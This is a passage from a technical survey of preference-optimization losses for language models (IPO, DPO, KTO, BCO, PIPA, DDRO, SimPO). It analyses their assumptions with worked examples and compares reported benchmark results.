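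The solution is unique only if μ covers the same responses as the reference policy, so IPO shares DPO's coverage problem. IPO also keeps the optimality assumption, as Hu and colleagues point out, so the equation for h may describe a policy that a real network cannot reach. In that case, IPO minimizes the squared error over the pairs in the data, while the objective itself would weight errors by how often the policy produces each response.

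### One-sided labels

Most preference data contains one judgment per pair, so the observed preference probability is always 0 or 1. Suppose a single judge chose a in the two-response example. The DPO loss then has its minimum at infinity, where a has probability 1 for every β and every reference policy that gives both responses nonzero probability. Hu and colleagues show that this also holds for the f-divergence versions of DPO. The penalty meant to keep the model near the reference policy therefore has no effect on the solution.

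When τ = 1, IPO stops at h = 0.5, where the probability of a is 0.29. If the judge had chosen b, it would have stopped at h = −0.5, where the probability of a is 0.13. Over many similar prompts with one judgment each, h averages 0.23, the same value that exact preference probabilities give. DPO would send the probability of a to 1 on the 73 percent of prompts where the judge chose a, and to 0 on the others.

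With the same labels, the ideal reward gap in two-stage RLHF is also infinite. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that RLHF is less affected because developers regularize its reward model, which keeps it from fitting the labels perfectly, whereas DPO has no separate reward model.

Their original evidence came from small problems with no prompt and no language model. In one, the policy had a free parameter for each of three responses, and the data held one judgment per pair: a over b, b over c and a over c. They trained for 18,000 steps and repeated every run with 10 random seeds. DPO moved all the probability to response a at every value of τ they tried, while IPO stayed closer to the uniform reference policy as τ grew.

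They also report that DPO drives the probability of a response that never wins to zero, while IPO lowers it only gradually. The data set printed for this test cannot produce that result, because it contains only one win for a over b and one for b over a. With no comparison involving c, neither loss gives the parameter for c any gradient. The description fits a data set in which c loses once. If a also beats c, for example, DPO sends the probability of c to zero, while IPO with τ = 1 and a uniform reference policy leaves it at 0.23.

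*Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) criticizes IPO for giving every pair the same target, whether the two responses are nearly equal or far apart. This amplifies the training signal on close pairs and weakens it on clear ones. Repeated judgments would correct this because a split vote lowers the target, but one-sided labels contain no split votes.

A perfect fit can also leave the rejected response more probable. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) notes that IPO's target is the reference policy's log-odds plus 1/(2τ), which may not be enough to overturn the reference policy's bias. In the two-response example with one-sided labels, the probability of a exceeds one half only if τ is below 0.36. The log-probabilities of long responses can differ by dozens, so a typical τ overturns few such biases unless the training software averages over tokens, which changes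 the scale. The target also doesn't determine where the probability goes, since h can stay the same while both responses become less likely. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) analyzes this effect for both IPO and DPO.

### Hinge, squared and other loss shapes

*Generalized Preference Optimization* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) treats a judgment as a yes-or-no classification problem, so any classification loss f yields a preference loss, E[f(βh)]. The logistic loss gives DPO, the squared loss gives IPO with β = 2τ, and the hinge loss gives the core of SLiC, a 2023 method that also trains the model to imitate good responses.

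If a share p of the judges prefers a in one pair, training on that pair minimizes p · f(m) + (1 − p) · f(−m), where m = βh. Solving this for each shape gives the following values, which show what the shape implies about the judges.

| Loss | f(m) | m if 73% prefer a | m if all prefer a | Implied link between m and p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic (DPO) | log(1 + e^(−m)) | 1 | No limit | p = σ(m), Bradley-Terry |
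| Exponential | e^(−m) | 0.5 | No limit | p = σ(2m), Bradley-Terry on another scale |
| Savage | 1/(1 + e^m)² | 1 | No limit | p = σ(m), Bradley-Terry |
| Squared (IPO) | (m − 1)² | 0.46 | 1 | p = (1 + m)/2, a straight line |
| Truncated squared | max(0, 1 − m)² | 0.46 | 1 or more | The same line for p strictly between 0 and 1 |
| Hinge (SLiC) | max(0, 1 − m) | 1 | 1 or more | None; m shows only which side has the majority |

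The exponential and Savage losses therefore implicitly reintroduce the Bradley-Terry curve and its unlimited margin. The hinge loss limits the margin to 1, but it gives the same margin for a 51 percent majority as for a 99 percent majority.

*Cal-DPO* (2024) lists not requiring Bradley-Terry as a potential advantage of both SLiC and IPO. The point is stronger for IPO, because with more than two responses its squared loss recovers p(y ≻ μ) even when no straight line fits the preferences. IPO therefore does not simply replace Bradley-Terry with a linear choice model. Tang and colleagues write that such formulas for the learned reward exist only in a few special cases. They discuss two, the squared loss in general and the logistic loss when Bradley-Terry is true, and give none for the hinge loss, which SLiC uses.

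### Later tests of the protection against overfitting

Tang and colleagues compared these shapes on a summarization task in 2024. They used an 11-billion-parameter model as the true judge so they could measure quality directly. They trained with each loss for 20,000 steps at many values of β and tested a checkpoint every 2,000 steps.

Every loss overfitted, including the squared one. The win rate rose and then fell as the policy moved away from its starting point. The best win rates were similar across losses and came at similar KL divergences. The best β was about 1 for the squared and truncated squared losses and closer to 10 for most of the others. The squared losses kept the policy closer to the reference at large β, but the loss shapes hardly differed at small β. In a second test, PaLM 2 compared the summaries on 2,000 examples, and the choice of β again appeared to matter more than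 the shape of the loss.

The theory predicts part of this near the start of training. For small margins, a smooth loss behaves like a squared loss with a rescaled β, and for the logistic loss the factor is one half. DPO therefore needs about twice IPO's β for the same regularization early in training. DPO's margin becomes unlimited only when the loss is fully minimized, which may never happen when training a language model.

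IPO also doesn't control the KL divergence directly, because it restrains the log ratios of responses in the data, while the KL divergence averages over responses the current policy would generate. In the summarization runs, the average squared log-ratio difference on the data rose from about 0.03 to 3 while the KL divergence rose from about 0.3 to 30. With a small β, the two were only loosely related.

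The bounded target in IPO's loss matters most when training runs long on one-sided labels. In ordinary runs, a larger β or earlier stopping gives DPO much of the same protection. IPO has scored both above and below DPO on benchmarks, as the earlier MMLU-Pro and AlpacaEval 2 results showed.

### Cyclic preferences and divided judges

The strongest reason to drop Bradley-Terry is that one reward per response may not exist. Higuchi and Suzuki give a short proof. Suppose judges prefer a to b, b to c and c to a, each with the same probability t. Under Bradley-Terry, the log-odds must add up to zero around the cycle, so no reward can produce a value of t other than one half, however much data there is.

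Preferences can form a cycle even when every judge is consistent. If a third of the judges rank the responses a, b, c, another third b, c, a, and the rest c, a, b, then two thirds prefer a to b, two thirds prefer b to c, and two thirds prefer c to a. This is Condorcet's paradox from voting theory. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) also attributes cycles to responses having several qualities, with a different one deciding each comparison.

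Pooled comparisons can hide disagreement even when the preferences form no cycle. An even split between a and b could mean that all the annotators are indifferent or that two groups hold firm, opposite views. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* cites a proof that annotator types cannot be identified from pairwise judgments, and that identifying them requires rankings of at least three responses. The proof doesn't measure how much real annotators differ.

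*Preference learning made easy* (Zhang and Ranganath, 2025) compares a model that scores each response separately with one that reads both responses together. On Anthropic's dialogue data, the first predicted 81.4 percent of preferences and the second 85.2 percent. On OpenAssistant, whose annotators rank all the responses to a prompt, separate scoring did better, with 82.8 percent against 80.5 percent. This is what we would expect if a single score fits the OpenAssistant data better than the Anthropic data. But another model supplied the preference labels for both data sets, so the figures reflect people's choices only indirectly.

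Cyclic preferences don't create a contradiction in IPO, but IPO can't represent them because it also reduces each response to one number. In the symmetric cycle with a uniform μ, every response wins half its comparisons on average, and IPO leaves the reference policy unchanged. If a makes up most of μ, IPO favors c, which beats a. If developers then collect new data from the updated policy, c becomes more common and IPO begins to favor b. Nash learning from human feedback instead looks for a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. According to the survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), an online version of IPO is equivalent to Nash-MD, an algorithm for finding such a policy.

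Higuchi and Suzuki's own method, DDRO, learns from responses labeled good or bad instead of from pairs, and estimates the ratio between the two distributions. They prove that it converges to the distribution of good responses without assuming a preference model. Their proof requires the reference policy to produce good responses at the same rate for every prompt, which is unlikely when some prompts are much harder than others. With Pythia models and LLaMA 7B, DDRO matched or slightly beat DPO on five benchmarks, including GSM8K and AlpacaEval. None of those benchmarks tests for cyclic preferences, so the results don't show that the Bradley-Terry assumption limited DPO's performance.

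### Bradley-Terry as a ranking loss

Defenders of Bradley-Terry can reply that a reward only needs to put responses in the right order, not predict what share of judges will prefer each one. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) make this argument in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*. They treat Bradley-Terry as one of several losses that can produce the right order, and propose an ordinary classifier as another. They compared the options in more than 12,000 training runs with six base models.

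The argument works well for choosing the best of several finished responses, where only the order counts. In training a policy under a KL penalty, the size of the reward gap also matters, because it determines how far the policy moves. In the two-response example, doubling the gap from 1 to 2 keeps the order but raises the optimal probability of response a from 0.405 to 0.65. Sun and colleagues also assume that every response has a true utility, so their argument doesn't cover cyclic preferences.

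A version of the reply does hold for cycles. Suppose the data consists of independent draws from μ and a best-fitting Bradley-Terry reward exists. Setting the derivative of the loss to zero shows that, for every response y,

E[σ(r(y) − r(y′))] = p(y ≻ μ),

where the average runs over rivals y′ from μ. The left side increases with r(y), so the fitted reward ranks responses exactly as IPO's reward does, whether or not Bradley-Terry is true. DPO and IPO then differ in how far apart they place the responses, and not in their order. Voting theory calls a ranking by average pairwise wins a Borda count, and Mohri and Zhong (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, cite work that describes DPO in those terms.

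The last experiment by Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues used four responses and a uniform reference policy. The first response beats the second with probability 0.99, the second beats the third with probability 0.75, and the third beats the first with probability 0.75. The fourth beats each of the others with probability 0.75. They report that at τ = 0.1, IPO chose the fourth response and DPO chose the first. They attribute DPO's choice to the first response's 0.99 probability of beating the second.

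If all pairs are equally common, DPO's reported choice cannot be its exact optimum. The fourth response wins 69 percent of its comparisons on average (counting a comparison with itself as half a win) and the first wins 50 percent, so the Bradley-Terry fit gives the fourth the highest reward. Its reward is about 0.85 higher than the first's, which at τ = 0.1 would give it nearly all the probability. DPO's reported choice must therefore come from the sampled data or the training. The explanation fits the log-odds version of ΨPO better, although even there the 0.99 would have to exceed 0.996 for the first response to score highest. That version and DPO are the same only when Bradley-Terry holds.

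Mohri and Zhong doubt that standard losses guarantee even a correct ranking. Their proof uses a pair of responses to which every available scoring function gives nearly equal scores. A function that scores everything zero has almost the lowest possible loss on this pair but doesn't rank it correctly, so a nearly minimal loss can't guarantee a low ranking error for every data distribution. The theorem is narrower than their claim that driving the loss to zero can leave the ranking wrong, because the loss in the proof is far from zero and its exact minimizer ranks the pair correctly.

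They treat IPO as a squared loss with the built-in margin that their theory requires. Because a uniform margin forces a model to separate responses that mean the same thing, they propose SA-DPO, which scales the margin with the difference in meaning. They report a head-to-head win rate of 58.5 percent for SA-DPO.

### What IPO's objective measures

Zhang and Ranganath consider evaluations of a policy that use only preference data. They require the evaluation to rise with the preference probability when the prompt and both responses are fixed, and to weight prompts, responses and competing responses by how often they occur. They prove that only a win rate against a chosen set of competing responses meets both requirements, possibly with an increasing function applied to each preference probability.

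Without its KL penalty, the ΨPO objective is such a win rate, with Ψ as the transformation. IPO sets Ψ to the identity, which makes this the ordinary win rate against μ. In the two-response example, let μ be the reference policy, which wins against itself 50 percent of the time. The IPO policy with τ = 1 wins 50.9 percent of the time with a KL divergence of 0.005, and the DPO policy with β = 1 wins 54.7 percent with a KL divergence of 0.110. A policy that always answers a would win 68 percent.

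Lowering IPO's squared loss doesn't always improve the policy, because the loss is not a win rate. The loss on a and b can fall while probability moves to a third response that is missing from the data and that judges dislike. DPO has the same weakness. Zhang and Ranganath recommend choosing checkpoints for such losses by measured win rate instead of by the loss.

They also prove that, under Bradley-Terry and without a KL penalty, every increasing Ψ leads to the same best policy. The choice of Ψ can matter once there is a penalty or Bradley-Terry fails. To compare choices, they trained Pythia 2.8B with PPO on the identity, logarithm and log-odds versions of the objective, using two data sets and four penalty strengths. No version was consistently best. On the dialogue data, the best win rate over the starting model was 69.9 percent for the identity and 70.5 percent for the log-odds, and on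 OpenAssistant both reached 66.7 percent. Runs with lower training loss tended to have higher win rates, whichever Ψ they used. Because these runs optimized the objective directly, they do not test IPO's offline loss.

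## KTO: learning from single responses judged good or bad

DPO and IPO need two responses to the same prompt, but a thumbs-up button in a chat product yields one response with one verdict. KTO (Kahneman-Tversky optimization) trains on such single labels. It keeps DPO's log ratio as the score, but replaces the pairwise choice model with a model of how a person values one outcome, based on research on how people judge gambles.

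### From gambles to a loss

Prospect theory, the work of the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, describes how people value uncertain amounts of money. They judge an outcome z by its distance from a reference point z₀:

v(z) = (z − z₀)^α for gains, and v(z) = −λ(z₀ − z)^α for losses.

In experiments with monetary gambles, the median person had α = 0.88 and λ = 2.25. A gain of $100 then has a value of 57.5, and a loss of $100 has a value of −129.5. The exponent α makes each further dollar count for less, and λ expresses loss aversion. The full theory also includes a weighting function that describes how people overestimate rare events. KTO leaves it out because someone who reads one answer doesn't see the model's whole distribution of answers.

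Ethayarajh and colleagues replaced the power function, which made training numerically unstable, with the logistic function. It also flattens in both directions away from the reference point, at a speed that β controls. Two weights, λ_D for desirable responses and λ_U for undesirable ones, take the place of λ. The score of a response is its log ratio minus the reference point,

s(x, y) = log[π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] − z₀, with z₀ = KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref) for the prompt x,

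and the loss is λ_D[1 − σ(βs)] if the label is "good" and λ_U[1 − σ(−βs)] if it is "bad".

Take the prompt with two responses, where the reference policy gives a and b probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8. Suppose that training has raised a to 0.4, both weights are 1 and β = 1. The reference point is then 0.105. One user marks a as good and another marks b as bad:

| | a, marked good | b, marked bad |
|---|---|---|
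| Log ratio | 0.693 | −0.288 |
| Score | 0.588 | −0.392 |
| Loss | 0.357 | 0.403 |
| Push on the log-probability | +0.230 | −0.241 |

The gradient has magnitude λβσ(βs)[1 − σ(βs)] because training treats z₀ as a constant. One gradient step with a learning rate of 1 on the log-odds of a against b raises the probability of a from 0.40 to 0.457.

### Where training ends

Now suppose that 73 percent of judges prefer a, and that each judgment becomes two labels, "good" for the winner and "bad" for the loser. Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that, with equal weights, the KTO update always raises the odds of the response the majority prefers. They present this as an advantage over DPO, whose optimum in this example still favors b.

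But if every update raises those odds, training can settle only on a policy that always answers a, even when the majority is 51 percent. The reference policy and β affect only how fast the policy moves, although the updates shrink during training and a finite run stops before the policy always answers a.

This happens because KTO's objective uses the probability σ(βs) that the formula assigns to the observed label, whereas maximum likelihood uses its logarithm. Suppose a forecaster is paid the probability she gave to the actual outcome. For an event that happens 73 percent of the time, she does best to announce 100 percent, which earns her 0.73 on average, compared with 0.61 for announcing 73 percent.

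### What is derived and what is analogy

The log ratio comes from DPO's optimality argument, in which β times the log ratio of the exact optimum equals r(x, y) − β log Z(x). KTO has no second response to cancel the partition function, but its reference point does the same job. Averaging the equation over the policy's own responses shows that β · KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref) is the average reward minus β log Z(x). Subtracting this leaves

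βs(x, y) = r(x, y) − average reward under the policy.

At the optimum of the example, where a has probability 0.405, subtracting 0.405 from the rewards of 1 and 0 gives scores of 0.595 and −0.405. Ethayarajh and colleagues justify this reference point differently. They assume that people judge a response against everything the model might have written. They also prove that adding a constant to all rewards changes the values people assign without changing preferences. That theorem assumes a fixed reference point. If the reference point is the average reward, it shifts by the same constant and the values don't change.

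The logistic curve and the two weights have no such derivation and only loosely imitate human valuation. In the original theory, λ applies to outcomes below the reference point, but in KTO the weight depends on the label, so a response marked good gets λ_D even when its score is negative. The default weights are equal, so KTO normally has no loss aversion. For balanced data, the recommended ratio of λ_D to λ_U is between 1 and 1.5, which favors gains. Setting λ_D to half of λ_U, close to the human ratio, lowered accuracy on BBH, a collection of hard reasoning tasks, from 52.6 to 30.5 percent.

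Such a setting can fail when the labels come from comparisons. With λ_U = 2.25λ_D, training on balance pushes down the probability of the response most judges prefer, unless at least 69 percent of them prefer it. Below that share, both responses would lose probability to text that nobody judged. Ethayarajh and colleagues themselves consider it almost certain that people value text differently from monetary gambles.

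### The reference point in practice

Computing z₀ as defined would require sampling from the policy at every step, which is slow. KTO instead takes the examples that the hardware processes together (a microbatch) and pairs each prompt with the next prompt's response. It averages the log ratios of these mismatched pairs, replaces a negative average with zero, and uses the result as its estimate of z₀ for every example in the microbatch.

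This estimate has several biases. A reply to a different question is not a sample of what the policy would write, so the average isn't a KL divergence. If training makes bad responses less likely whatever the prompt, the estimate is too low. Clamping at zero raises it by an amount that depends on m. For example, if the log ratios of mismatched pairs average zero with a standard deviation of 10, the clamped estimate averages about 2.0 with four pairs and 0.5 with 64. Sharing one estimate across prompts also means that Z(x), which varies by prompt, no longer cancels exactly.

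Because no gradient flows through z₀, these errors change the size of each response's gradient but never reverse it. With β = 0.1, an error of 2 on a response whose true score is zero reduces the gradient by one percent. The error matters more for long responses, whose log ratios can reach the flat parts of the sigmoid. In the original tests, holding z₀ at zero lowered scores by 4.0 points on GSM8K and 3.6 on BBH.

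Hugging Face's *KTO Trainer*, the documentation of a widely used implementation, requires at least two examples per device because the KL estimate pairs each prompt with a response from another example. It advises at least four and warns that the estimate remains poor if each step processes few examples, even when the effective batch is large. The trainer also offers a related loss without the KL term. Ethayarajh and colleagues say that z₀ = 0 is adequate after supervised fine-tuning on the same good responses, because the estimate then quickly approaches zero.

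### The experiments of 2024

Ethayarajh and colleagues first compared KTO with DPO on Pythia models of 1.4 to 12 billion parameters and Llama models of 7, 13 and 30 billion. They split each preference pair into one good and one bad example. GPT-4 then compared the models' outputs with the responses used for fine-tuning. After supervised fine-tuning, KTO was competitive with DPO at every size. Without supervised fine-tuning, KTO was significantly better on Llama 7B and 30B, where DPO produced long, rambling answers. The two methods did not differ significantly on the Pythia models.

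Splitting pairs assumes that every winner is good and every loser bad. When both responses are excellent, half of the training signal pushes an excellent response down. Even so, a 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned from Mistral 7B did better with KTO than with DPO on most tests after one pass through UltraFeedback:

| Training | GSM8K | BBH | TydiQA | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 40.0 | 44.1 | 36.5 | 7.8 |
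| KTO, both responses | 53.5 | 52.6 | 31.2 | 12.5 |
| KTO, one response per prompt | 50.0 | 49.9 | 37.7 | 11.6 |

The result reversed on TydiQA, a multilingual question-answering test, except when KTO was trained on only one response per prompt. That version used half the data and kept most of the gains on the other tests, so KTO doesn't depend on having both responses in a pair.

To test unbalanced labels, the team discarded up to 90 percent of the good responses for Llama 7B, leaving one for every ten bad ones. With λ_D raised to 13.33 to compensate, KTO still outperformed DPO trained on all the pairs. On OpenAssistant data, Mistral 7B won 65.2 percent of comparisons judged by GPT-4 when trained with KTO and 60.0 percent when trained with DPO, a difference within the margin of error. Human judges made 214 comparisons for each method, and KTO won 72.9 percent and DPO 62.1 percent, a significant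 difference.

Ethayarajh and colleagues attribute these results partly to noise in public preference data. A response marked good with βs = −4 receives only 7 percent of the maximum weight, so KTO gives little weight to examples that contradict what the policy has learned. DPO gives a pair with a margin of −4 nearly its full weight. The same property can make KTO neglect examples that are correct but hard, and Ethayarajh and colleagues expect DPO to do better on data with little noise and few contradictions. Cyclic preferences are one kind of contradiction, and they largely cancel in KTO because each response in a symmetric cycle is a winner as often as a loser.

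### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

KTO does not consistently outperform DPO. *PIPA* (Wang, Li and Liu, 2025) used both methods to train two 7-billion-parameter mathematics models on solutions written by DeepSeek-based models. On GSM8K, KTO beat DPO by 8.3 points with the DeepSeek model but trailed it by 4.7 with the Qwen model. KTO may therefore work better on data resembling the model's own output, though two models are too few to establish this. Adding the wrong solutions that had no correct solution to pair with changed KTO's results by only −0.7 and +2.0 points. This only weakly supports the original hope that more labels would make up for a weaker signal.

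*Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) found almost no difference between KTO and DPO for teaching a model new facts. On QuALITY, a reading-comprehension test, KTO scored 54.47 percent and DPO 54.64, and neither beat a model given only further pretraining. Both used a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend ten times that rate for KTO because its gradients are smaller, so using the same rate for both may have put KTO at a disadvantage. Hugging Face advises a lower maximum for KTO, usually 10⁻⁶ at β = 0.1.

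In one newer test, the claim that KTO can do without supervised fine-tuning held only within the training domain. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, trained Llama-3.1-8B on summaries of Reddit posts and tested it on news articles as well. Skipping fine-tuning lowered KTO's win rate only slightly on Reddit, from 81.1 to 79.0 percent, but lowered it from 51.1 to 41.0 percent on news. DPO's win rate on news rose from 38.3 to 58.1 percent without fine-tuning.

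KTO omits prospect theory's account of how people distort probabilities. *Humanline* (Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh, 2025), which shares two authors with the KTO paper, builds these distortions into DPO, KTO and the reinforcement learning algorithm GRPO. It reports that training on offline data with the modified losses can match online training while running up to six times faster.

### Restoring the logarithm

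Jung, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, instead treat the labels as an ordinary classification problem and train the implicit reward to predict them by maximum likelihood. They prove that for a good and a bad response to the same prompt, the resulting loss is always above the DPO loss. To narrow the gap, their method, BCO, subtracts a reference point δ from each implicit reward, where δ is halfway between the average implicit rewards of good and bad responses. *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* (2026) says that subtracting δ keeps the gradients informative.

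An upper bound on a loss can reach its minimum at a different point than the loss itself. With the 73 to 27 split and β = 1, BCO gives a score of 1 to response a and −1 to response b, so the reward gap is 2, twice DPO's. Response a ends at a probability of 0.65, compared with 0.405 under DPO.

The bound also requires good and bad labels to come from the same prompts. If a model writes well and codes badly, its thumbs-up data will be mostly writing and its thumbs-down data mostly code. BCO corrects for this by training a small classifier to tell the two sets of prompts apart and using its predictions to reweight the bad examples.

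On Anthropic's dialogue data, KTO improved win rate about half as much as DPO. Maximum likelihood without the shift also did worse than DPO, and adding the shift helped considerably. In the original KTO tests, a logarithmic value function lowered GSM8K accuracy from 53.5 to 42.5 percent, but that version kept KTO's own reference point. Jung and colleagues used the same training settings for every loss, which may again have hurt KTO's results.

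### PIPA: maximum likelihood with a prior constraint

PIPA (prior-informed preference alignment) starts with the distribution of good responses, p(y|x, good). Fitting this distribution by maximum likelihood is supervised fine-tuning on the good examples, which ignores the bad ones. Learning from the bad examples requires an assumption that links the distributions of good and bad responses. PIPA has two versions, each with a different assumption. Both use a small extra output on the network to learn g(x), the share of responses to prompt x that are good.

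PIPA-M assumes that good and bad responses together make up the reference distribution, so the probability that a response is good is π_θ(y|x)g(x)/π_ref(y|x). PIPA-N assumes that the reference distribution describes only the bad responses. Bayes' theorem then gives the log-odds of "good" as the log ratio plus log[g(x)/(1 − g(x))], which makes PIPA-N equivalent to BCO with a learned reference point for each prompt.

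Wang and colleagues prove that KTO fits the same scheme, with the probability in place of its logarithm and an assumed share of good responses. The implied odds of bad to good responses are e^KL, so they rise from even at the start of training to about 20 to 1 when the KL divergence reaches 3, although the data hasn't changed. The proof omits β, so it covers KTO only at β = 1, but their experiments used β = 0.1.

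| Loss | DeepSeek, GSM8K | DeepSeek, MATH | Qwen, GSM8K | Qwen, MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, pairs | 68.39 | 46.94 | 67.17 | 47.78 |
| KTO, all labels | 76.04 | 46.72 | 64.44 | 47.08 |
| PIPA-M, all labels | 79.08 | 51.04 | 74.75 | 52.78 |
| PIPA-N, all labels | 80.97 | 52.22 | 74.22 | 52.00 |

The gains are large, but the assumptions about the reference distribution probably don't explain them. The reference model had been fine-tuned on correct solutions, so it matched neither assumption. Training reference models that fit the assumptions better slightly lowered accuracy. The learned share g(x) matters more. In a GSM8K test with labels for each step of a solution, fixing g(x) at one half lowered PIPA-M's accuracy from 78.24 to 73.54 percent. PIPA also predicts the label at every token, while KTO scores the whole answer, so the methods in the table differ in their factorizations as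 well as their assumptions.

### Direct Density Ratio Optimization

Direct Density Ratio Optimization (DDRO) shares PIPA-M's assumption about the reference policy, but with one constant share t of good responses for all prompts. Higuchi and Suzuki use this to express the ratio of the bad to the good distribution in terms of the policy:

g_θ(y|x) = [π_ref(y|x)/π_θ(y|x) − t]/(1 − t).

Training fits g_θ to the labels by minimizing the average of log(1 + g_θ) over good responses plus the average of log(1 + 1/g_θ) over bad ones. This sum is smallest when g_θ equals the true ratio, and π_θ then equals the distribution of good responses.

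In the example, suppose the reference policy writes the responses and users approve of a 73 percent of the time and of b 27 percent. The good share is t = 0.36, and DDRO's target gives a a probability of 0.405. Here is how the losses compare at β = 1, with whole-response labels at these approval rates and, for BCO, equally many labels for each response:

| Loss | Reference point or good share | Final probability of a |
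|---|---|---|
| KTO | KL divergence from the reference policy | Rises toward 1 |
| BCO | Midpoint of average implicit rewards | 0.65 |
| PIPA-N | Learned for each prompt | 0.65 |
| PIPA-M | Learned for each prompt | 0.405 |
| DDRO, without smoothing | One constant for all prompts | 0.405 |

DDRO's target is the reference policy with its bad responses filtered out, which limits how far training can move the policy. Since g_θ can't be negative, no response can become more than 1/t times as likely as under the reference policy. With t = 1/2, a 200-token response reaches that limit when each token becomes 0.35 percent more probable. On bad responses, the loss grows without bound as g_θ approaches zero, which may explain the gradient spikes that Higuchi and Suzuki observed.

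They reduced the spikes by passing each example's loss through a smoothing function, log σ. This changes the minimum. In the example, the smoothed loss without its KL penalty keeps falling until the probability a reaches 0.553, the highest value the formula permits. The proof that DDRO converges to the distribution of good responses therefore doesn't apply to the loss used in the experiments. The proof's error bound also contains one over the square of the smallest probability of any good response, a factor of about 10⁴³ if that probability is e^(−50).

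Whether DDRO beat KTO depended on what the benchmark measured. With LLaMA 7B trained on single labels from UltraFeedback, DDRO scored higher on GSM8K (9.9 percent against 5.9) and on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions (21.9 percent against 17.0). KTO did better on AlpacaEval, winning 66.4 percent of comparisons to DDRO's 52.8, and it also led by 13 to 15 points on three Pythia models. Higuchi and Suzuki describe KTO as slightly ahead on AlpacaEval, which understates the difference.

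## SimPO, ORPO and other losses that do not assume an optimal policy

DPO, IPO and KTO take their log ratio from the solution for an optimal policy. SimPO and several related losses skip that step and apply a choice model to a score chosen directly. These losses are simpler, but it is less clear which policy they train the model toward and what keeps the model near its starting point.

### Building SimPO's loss

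SimPO scores a response by its average log-probability per token, multiplied by a constant β:

s(x, y) = (β/|y|) · log π_θ(y|x),

where |y| is the number of tokens. Meng and colleagues put this score into Bradley-Terry and subtract a target margin γ:

L_SimPO = −E[log σ(s(x, y_w) − s(x, y_l) − γ)].

In SimPO, β sets the scale of the scores instead of the strength of a KL penalty. The gradient weight on a pair falls to one half when the preferred response's average log-probability per token exceeds the rejected response's by γ/β. For Mistral 7B, Meng and colleagues used β = 2.0 and γ = 1.6, so the required gap is 0.8. At that gap, the geometric mean of the token probabilities is 2.2 times as high for the preferred response as for the rejected one.

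With a margin, the formula is no longer a proper choice model. If two responses have equal scores and γ = 1, each has a 27 percent chance of beating the other, and the remaining 46 percent corresponds to no outcome in the data. Meng and colleagues note that statisticians call such a margin a home advantage, but SimPO always applies it against the response that won, whereas which team plays at home does not depend on the result.

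If both responses in the example are one token long and β = 1, the probability of response a under SimPO is 0.73 with γ = 0 and 0.84 with γ = 1. The reference probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8 do not affect these values, but they lower the probability under DPO to 0.405.

When the labels for a pair all favor the same response, SimPO's loss keeps falling as the score gap grows past γ, whereas IPO's loss is lowest at its target gap. Much of SimPO's gap has to come from making the rejected response less likely, because the preferred response's average log-probability cannot rise above zero. Suppose both responses average −0.5 per token and β = 2. Even if the preferred response became certain, the score gap would be only 1, short of a γ of 1.6. Meng and colleagues found that raising γ also lowered the likelihood of preferred responses, and that the win rate rose and then fell as γ increased.

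### Average or sum

Dividing by length is a choice about factorization, and it can reverse the ranking of two responses. Suppose one response has 10 tokens and a total log-probability of −20, and another has 20 tokens and a total of −30. The shorter response has the higher total, but the longer one has the higher average, −1.5 against −2. If judges prefer the shorter response, the pair is ranked correctly under a loss based on sums but incorrectly under SimPO. SimPO also gives each token of the shorter response twice the gradient weight of a token in the longer one.

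Meng and colleagues chose the average log-probability because a sum penalizes length. When the preferred response is the longer one, a loss on sums has to inflate the probability of long text to rank that response higher. Without length normalization, their models produced long, repetitive answers. The rank correlation between average log-probability and response length was 0.82 without normalization, 0.59 for DPO and 0.34 for SimPO.

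The average also has a length bias, because predictable padding raises it. If the 10-token response gains 10 more tokens with a log-probability of −0.1 each, its summed log-probability falls from −20 to −21, but its average rises from −2 to −1.05.

*The Hidden Infinity in Preference Learning* (2024) argues for length normalization by writing a language model's reward as length times a quality score and maximizing only the quality score. The essay argues that length is probably a spurious signal when the goal is to prevent harmful behavior, but that a longer answer may well be more helpful. It defines this objective without deriving it from how people judge. *Averaging log-likelihoods in direct alignment* (Grinsztajn, Flet-Berliac and colleagues, 2024) also proposes averaging because completions differ in length.

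### The link to generation

Meng and colleagues chose SimPO's score mainly because it approximates the quantity that guides generation. DPO's log ratio includes a reference policy that is not used during generation. After DPO training, the preferred response had the higher average log-probability in only about half of the training pairs. SimPO removes this mismatch by using the average log-probability as its score.

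The argument that SimPO's reward matches generation is loose, because the average log-probability it uses guides generation only when a decoder compares several candidate texts, as beam search can. In Meng and colleagues' tests, the models sampled one token at a time on AlpacaEval 2 and took the most probable token at each step on Arena-Hard. Neither procedure computes an average over the response. *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms* finds a gap between training and generation in both SimPO and DPO, and traces part of it to the importance of early tokens. All later tokens depend on the early ones, but SimPO's average gives every token equal weight.

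### The original results and later replications

In 2024, Meng and colleagues trained models of 7 and 8 billion parameters on UltraFeedback prompts. The Base models were first fine-tuned on open data. The Instruct models were ready-made chat models. They generated five responses per prompt, and the reward model PairRM picked the best and the worst. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

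| Loss | Mistral Base | Mistral Instruct | Llama 3 Base | Llama 3 Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 15.1% | 26.8% | 18.2% | 40.3% |
| SimPO | 21.5% | 32.1% | 22.0% | 44.7% |
| SimPO with γ = 0 | 16.8% | 30.9% | not reported | not reported |
| SimPO without length normalization | 11.9% | 19.1% | not reported | not reported |

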